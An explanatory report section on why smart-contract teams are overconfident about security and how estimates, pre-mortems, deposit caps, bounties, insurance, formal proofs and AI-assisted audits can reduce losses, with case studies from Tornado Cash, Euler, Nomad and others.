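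On 6 December 2026 researchers at the Ethereum Foundation warned that the cryptographic system BN254 "should now be treated as insecure". Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that the foundation thought today's computers could attack BN254, but that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were safe. According to White, who runs the site Web3 Is Going Just Great, the researcher Justin Drake saw a "material chance" that someone could drain Tornado Cash with a single forged proof, at a computing cost far below the value of its deposits. The foundation did not explain the weakness or say what an attack would cost, so outsiders could not check the warning. However, an explanation might have shown thieves how to carry out an attack.

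Tornado Cash held about $491 million at the time, and nobody can change its contracts. The foundation could only tell users to withdraw over the following weeks, without panic. Railgun and Privacy Pools, two other privacy tools that rely on the curve, held another $96 million. Neither years of correct withdrawals nor an audit that found every line correct could have revealed this danger, because the weakness was in an assumption about what attackers could compute.

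Users could reasonably act on the warning even though it was uncertain. Someone with $10,000 in Tornado Cash who saw a 5% chance of it being stolen had an expected loss of $500, probably far more than the cost of a withdrawal.

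## Practices that bring confidence closer to the facts

A team that cannot show its code is safe can still make its estimates more accurate and arrange the launch so that a wrong estimate does less damage. Limiting the damage is more dependable, because a limit on deposits works even if the team was wrong about the code.

### Estimates on paper

Before a launch, everyone with a say in it writes down the chance of a particular bad event and a reason for that estimate, without first hearing what the others think. The event must be one that people can later confirm did or didn't happen, such as "thieves take more than $1 million through a flaw in our contracts within a year", because a claim like "the code is secure" is too vague to score.

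At HealthCare.gov, asking staff to put a number on their confidence would have recorded the technicians' doubts, which they were sharing with one another by email, alongside their leaders' confidence. Asking Parity's developers for a number might have made them think about what a stranger could do with their ownerless library.

Thefts are too rare to show how accurate someone's forecasts are, so the team can also forecast events that will be settled within weeks, such as whether the next auditor will report a serious flaw or whether the load test will reach its target. Five forecasts a month give sixty results in a year, enough to reveal that events someone calls 90% likely happen only two thirds of the time. Someone who forecasts these events accurately may still misjudge the risk of theft.

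Training improves calibration up to a point. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the gain came from the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a lesson of less than an hour on people forecasting world politics in a tournament sponsored by US intelligence agencies. Over four years, the lesson improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%.

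Neither study involved software. The nearest evidence comes from the 12 software professionals whose estimate ranges improved with feedback but stayed too narrow, and they practised the same kind of estimate throughout. No study seems to have trained developers and then checked whether they judged the security of their own code any better. Because the skill carried over unevenly from one set of questions to another in the 1980 study, training is more likely to help a team predict schedules and test results than judge whether its code can withstand theft.

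An estimate of the risk of attack should also start from what happened to similar projects. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, attackers had hit 15.5% of the projects without an audit and 4.1% of those with one. A team that first puts its risk at 0.1% needs to explain why its project is some forty times safer than a typical audited one.

A team needs to estimate the likely size of a loss separately. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects 541 real attacks on smart contracts between 2020 and 2026. The attackers' median profit was $49,000, but the mean was $2.1 million because a few thefts were enormous. A team that plans for a typical theft will be unprepared for one as large as those that ruined The DAO and Nomad.

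Judging a project by similar ones misleads people when they choose the comparison that most favors their project. CMS staff compared HealthCare.gov with an earlier website that only displayed information, and Parity's users judged its wallet by looking at a client instead of another wallet. Someone outside the team should choose the comparison, or at least add a second one.

### Explaining a failure that has not happened

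In a pre-mortem, a method that the psychologist Gary Klein popularized, the leader asks the team to imagine that a year has passed and the project has failed disastrously. Everyone then spends a few minutes writing down why. Because the exercise assumes failure, a junior engineer can describe a weakness without seeming disloyal.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked people to assess a plan for handling a flu epidemic. A pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Lowering confidence is useful if people start out overconfident, but the experiment could not show how much confidence the plan deserved.

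Balancer's developers might have gained most from the method, because they had already written down the assumption that later failed. It would have been much better to assume that the rounding had emptied a pool and ask how than to ask whether its impact was likely to be "minimal".

Imagining failures in advance has limits. Slock.it's team and critics did this in great detail for The DAO, but nearly all the failures they imagined were about voting. People tend to imagine disasters they already know, so before starting the exercise, a team should invite someone who breaks smart contracts for a living and read out a list of past thefts.

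### The power to delay

CMS ran plenty of tests on HealthCare.gov but never decided which results would postpone the opening. The remedy is to write down those results before testing starts and let someone who gains nothing from the launch enforce the delay if any of them occur.

EOS was the only case with anything like this. Its block producer candidates, who did not work for Block.one, delayed the launch by eight days. But they stood to earn money from running the network, which gave them a reason not to wait too long, and the delay did not prevent the halt.

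An outsider who can veto a launch also needs to hear the warnings about it. At HealthCare.gov, someone who dealt only with senior officials, or only with technicians, would have missed some of them. The veto must be hard to bypass. When CMS's chief information security officer had doubts about the site, the head of the agency authorised it herself. These cases are the only evidence in this report for giving an outsider a veto, and none of them is a fair test of it.

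### Less money at risk

*General Philosophy*, a chapter of the same developers' guide that explains reentrancy, begins its advice with "Any non-trivial contract will have errors in it." It recommends limiting the money in a contract, building in a way to pause it, and releasing it in phases, with more use and testing in each.

The best-known limit on how much money a contract should hold dates from the day of The DAO theft, when Buterin (2016), in *Critical Update Re DAO Vulnerability*, told programmers to avoid contracts holding more than about $10 million. The DAO had held fifteen times that amount. Buterin exempted tokens whose value rests on an agreement outside Ethereum, such as Maker's, because their holders could agree to move to a new version after a bug.

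Buterin meant the $10 million limit to last only until programmers had more experience with such bugs or better tools. He did not define how much experience would be enough, and contracts later held far more, including $775 million in Balancer. If the limit ends when developers feel experienced, it relies on the same judgement it is supposed to guard against.

A limit on each contract also does little when many contracts share the same code. Parity's 587 frozen wallets held about $262,000 each on average, so nearly all of them were probably well under $10 million. If the two largest had kept to that limit, the freeze would still have locked up as much as $48 million, because every wallet needed the same library. The limit should apply to all the money that one mistake could affect, including money in copies of the contract.

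Another option is to limit how fast money can leave. If Nomad's bridge had released at most 5% of its $190 million an hour and its engineers had needed three hours to stop the theft, the thieves would have taken about $28 million instead of $186 million. The drawback is that honest customers would have to queue whenever many of them wanted to withdraw at once.

*General Philosophy* warns that every emergency feature adds complexity and gives attackers something more to exploit. Parity's "kill" function was one such feature, and a stranger used it to freeze the wallets.

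### Ethereum's slow start

Ethereum's launch in 2015 was much more cautious than those of the projects that people later built on it. Its developers were paying for bug reports months beforehand. *Getting to the Frontier* (Gupta, 2015) described a favourite find, a flaw that let anyone take money from another account by sending it a negative payment. *Jutta's update on bug bounty program and security audit* (Steiner, 2015) announced that the rewards would continue at least through the first phase of the live network. In May, *Olympic* (Buterin, 2015) invited the public to flood a test network with transactions and offered rewards for doing so.

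*Frontier is coming* (Tual, 2015) explained how the live network would open. At first, each block of transactions could use only 5,000 units of gas. The simplest payment uses 21,000, so nobody could move money, and operators had time to install the software. After a few days, an update would raise the limit to 3 million, enough for about 142 simple payments per block.

The developers also set up four "canary" contracts, each controlled by a different team member. If any two members switched theirs on, the software would stop adding blocks and prompt its operators to update. Tual promised "big (BIG) warning messages" before anyone could install the software, and refused to set up a countdown.

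The Ethereum network opened on 30 July after several postponements, as CoinDesk reported that day. Five days later, the Ethereum Foundation told users in *Ethereum Protocol Update 1* (2015) to treat keys generated with earlier versions of some of its software as compromised. The gas limit was still too low for a payment, so users learned of the problem before anyone could make one with a compromised key. This is the strongest evidence that the slow start was worthwhile.

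According to Ethereum Homestead's *History of Ethereum*, the network proved more capable and reliable than anyone had expected. One good launch isn't enough to tell how much the developers' caution contributed, and they had dropped some of their planned safeguards, including a limit on the rewards for running the network.

The caution also did not extend to what people built on Ethereum. The gas limit restricted payments for a few days but never restricted how much one contract could hold. Within ten months, investors had put $150 million into The DAO. Tual, who had written the July 2015 warnings, was by then at Slock.it, and in June 2016 he announced that none of that money was at risk.

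### Bounties and cover

A bug bounty pays outsiders to find flaws the team missed. Because theft may bring a prison sentence, a reward of 10% of the money at risk may be enough to persuade many people to report a flaw instead of exploiting it. The reward has to grow with the deposits, and the rewards at EOS and Nomad did not.

Even a large bounty may go unclaimed because nobody sees the flaw. Balancer's top bounty was about 4% of what the thief stole, and the rounding error behind the theft stayed in the code for more than four years. Developers should therefore not treat an unclaimed bounty as strong evidence that their code is safe.

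Euler Finance, a lending service that ran on smart contracts, lost $197 million on 13 March 2023. According to OODA Loop, a technology news site, an outside auditor had reviewed and approved the faulty code. The flaw was live for eight months despite a $1 million bounty for reporting bugs. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Euler Finance exploited for almost $200 million* notes that Euler was known for its many audits but had added the faulty function later, with less auditing.

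Euler also had cover, in which an insurer or auditor takes a fee and pays out if the code fails. The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023) reported the next day that Sherlock, which had audited and covered Euler's code, had agreed to pay $4.5 million. Sherlock had already sent $3.3 million.

Some of Euler's customers had bought their own cover from Nexus Mutual, whose members share risks and vote on each other's claims. According to Nexus Mutual's *Euler Finance Exploit*, it paid about $2.4 million on nine claims. It also paid $1 million to Sherlock, which had bought cover for claims it might have to pay.

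Sherlock and Nexus Mutual paid Euler and its customers about $6.9 million, or 3.5% of the loss. They paid promptly, but Sherlock admitted that its payment would "pale in comparison to the size of the hack".

The thief returned most of the customers' money. *How an elite team pressured a hacker to return $200 million* (Roberts, 2023) describes the campaign that led to this. On 3 April, Euler announced that it had recovered all the recoverable funds. Nexus Mutual then asked the nine claimants, who were about to be repaid twice, to return its payments, and eight agreed while one refused.

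An auditor who must pay for a failure has good reason to look hard, but Sherlock had money at stake and still missed the flaw. Insurance might have helped Nomad more. An insurer has to specify which version of the code it covers, so Nomad would have had to tell it that most of the deployed file had changed since the audit.

The price of insurance is also a public estimate of risk, made by someone who loses money if it is too low. If a year's cover costs 3% of the sum insured and the insurer expects to keep a third of that for costs and profit, the insurer is acting as though the chance of a total loss is about 2% a year. A team that privately believes the chance is 0.1% should find out why the insurer disagrees.

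The price of insurance may still be wrong, because few firms sell such cover and they may rely on the same audits as everyone else. The amount of cover on offer is also informative. If an insurer will cover only $5 million of a $200 million contract at 3%, nobody has put a price on the other $195 million.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification proves a statement about every possible input to a program, rather than testing a sample of them. It used to take experts years, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote the proofs in a project with the company Theorem and also found bugs that people had missed for years.

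EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude spent a few weeks proving properties of 239 small test programs, each of which feeds data into a library. For any input under 64 megabytes, each program finishes without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own checks. A separate program, Rocq, checked every proof. The proofs assume a single-threaded program, a particular type of processor and a fixed amount of memory, and they don't establish that the libraries are otherwise free of bugs.

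Proofs of this kind might have caught the EOS flaw that Chen and Peng found, a safety check that did nothing in the release version. Claude's proofs cover the compiled program, so the missing check would have made the proof fail. The work would have been harder, though, because an EOS node is far more complicated than a small test program.

The DAO, Nomad and Balancer paid the wrong people without crashing, so a useful proof would have needed a rule about who may receive how much. For Nomad, a natural rule would be that the bridge pays out only for messages that someone has proved. An attempt to prove that the June 2022 code followed this rule would have failed if it had used the bridge's real starting root, zero. With any other starting root, the attempt could have succeeded even though the bridge was just as easy to rob.

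Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that writing the specification is now the hard part, because AI has made proofs so much easier to produce. They work for a company that sells verification, but they give measured examples. In one, researchers had leading AI models describe existing software in a formal language. The descriptions scored nearly 100% on grammar but only about 46% on matching the real code.

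Another of their examples shows how a false statement can pass a proof checker. Researchers gave an AI model a deliberately wrong algebra statement: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 5 × 9 = 45. The model translated the statement into formal language but declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any statement can be proved from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

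Human experts make such mistakes too. Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography consultancy, examined a library whose formal specification of a US encryption standard had described the wrong calculation since its first version in 2024. The developers had set the proof checker to assume that the code matched the specification, so nobody noticed the mismatch.

A proved program also depends on the software that runs it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how a researcher tested a compression program that had a complete proof and found a memory error in the system that ran it.

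Writing the specification first can reveal design mistakes before any code exists. The developers of the Monad blockchain began modelling its rule on how much money an account must keep in reserve while that rule existed only as a document. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that within a few weeks the attempted proof had exposed a mistake in the design. Slock.it never wrote an independent specification of The DAO, so it had nothing to compare its code with.

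### AI reviewers and AI thieves

AI systems have become useful reviewers of smart contracts within about a year. The most realistic comparison with people comes from the audit firm Dedaub. Mansouri's November 2026 post *AI Smart Contract Audit* describes giving AI agents the code from eight of the firm's past audits, without the reports. The auditors had found 61 serious bugs in that code.

| Severity | Found by the auditors | Also found by at least one AI agent |
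|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 6 |
| High | 14 | 11 |
| Medium | 39 | 15 |

In the six Solidity audits, the typical agent found 45% of the serious bugs, up from 23% in June. The agents also found 16 serious bugs that the auditors had missed, though none was critical. If the agents count as one reviewer and the auditors as another, the formula for two overlapping reviews gives an estimate of about 92 serious bugs, roughly 15 of them still unfound. The real total is probably higher, because both reviewers are likely to miss the subtle bugs.

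Mansouri, whose firm sells audits, concludes that AI cannot yet replace an audit. But the sample was small, and the firm ran each agent only once. The original auditors had also worked without AI, so the results don't show what people and AI achieve together.

Scores also depend on how the test is set up. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reported in February that its best agent scored 71.0% at exploiting known flaws, against 33.3% for a model about six months older. OpenZeppelin then found that at least four flaws labelled as serious in the test could not be exploited.

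*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested AI agents on 22 thefts that happened after the models came out, so the models could not have learned about them in training. The best agent identified 65% of the flaws, but none of 110 attempts to carry out an attack made a profit.

Huang and colleagues got very different results in June with newer models. Their strongest agent scored 43.7% at carrying out attacks on private copies of the blockchains. It made $57.4 million in simulated profit across 200 cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case. But the researchers told the agents which function had the flaw and what kind of flaw it was, and many of the thefts were old enough that the models could have read about them. The same agent scored 37.5% when it had to find the flaw itself and 23.4% when it had to repair one.

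A thief needs only one usable flaw in any contract, while an auditor has to find every flaw in a particular one. The thief can also act at once, whereas repairs take time, and nobody can repair an immutable contract. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws that its models had found in open-source software and knew of repairs to 629, or 12%. Few of these reports are likely to be false alarms, since Anthropic says that 90.6% were real when reviewers checked 1,752 flaws that one of its models had rated as serious.

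As searching for flaws gets easier, a long clean record also becomes less reassuring. Axiom, a company that verifies cryptographic code, describes a flaw in Orchard, the part of the cryptocurrency Zcash that hides payments. The flaw went undetected through four years of testing and audits until a security researcher found it with an Anthropic model. Balancer's older pools had a similar record when thieves robbed them.

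It is sensible to run each new leading model over all code that still holds money, on the assumption that thieves will do the same. Mansouri puts the cost of a single prompt to a leading model at $13 to $22 per 10,000 lines. But Peng and colleagues warn that an AI scan alone could create "a false sense of security", since even the best agent missed more than half of the flaws in their main test.

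### A worked example

In this example, a team has written a contract, and customers have promised to deposit $50 million. The team first guesses that there is a 1% chance thieves will empty the contract within a year. It then makes a new estimate based on similar projects and keeps a record. All the figures are invented except the share of unaudited projects that attackers hit.

| Stage | Chance of losing everything within a year | Reason written down |
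|---|---|---|
| First guess | 1% | "We tested it thoroughly" |
| Before any audit | 15% | Attackers hit 15.5% of unaudited projects. Many of those thefts were small, but $50 million will attract more effort |
| After the first audit, which found a critical flaw | 20% | The team repaired it, but its own tests should have caught it, so there may be others |
| After the second audit, which found nothing serious | 15% | The second auditor may share the first one's blind spots |

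The rise to 20% is a judgement. The fall to 15% comes from the earlier model of audits, in which some flaws are hard for any auditor to find. The second auditor misses about 71% of the flaws the first one missed, so the new estimate is (0.20 × 0.71) ÷ (0.20 × 0.71 + 0.80), or about 15%. If the auditors were fully independent, it would be 9%.

With $50 million in the contract, a 15% chance of losing it all means an expected loss of $7.5 million. The team has $3 million in reserve and can buy $1 million of insurance, so it could refund customers up to $4 million. It therefore caps total deposits at $4 million in the contract's code. This reduces the expected loss to $600,000, which the team and its insurer would bear instead of the customers. The team also offers a bug bounty of $400,000, a tenth of the cap, from the same reserve.

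The team also records what would justify raising the limit: a third review by a firm that uses formal proofs, a check by the newest AI models that finds no flaws, and enough reserves and cover to refund the larger sum. An adviser with no stake in the project must agree to the increase. Months without an attack will count for little, because $4 million attracts fewer thieves than $50 million would.

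If nobody robs the contract in its first year, the 1% guess will get a better Brier score than the 15% estimate, but that will be very weak evidence that the guess was more accurate. The team had also given a 10% chance that the first auditor would find a critical flaw. The auditor found one, so that forecast scored (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1. Though only one result, it was the team's first evidence of its own overconfidence, and it came before any customer had deposited money.
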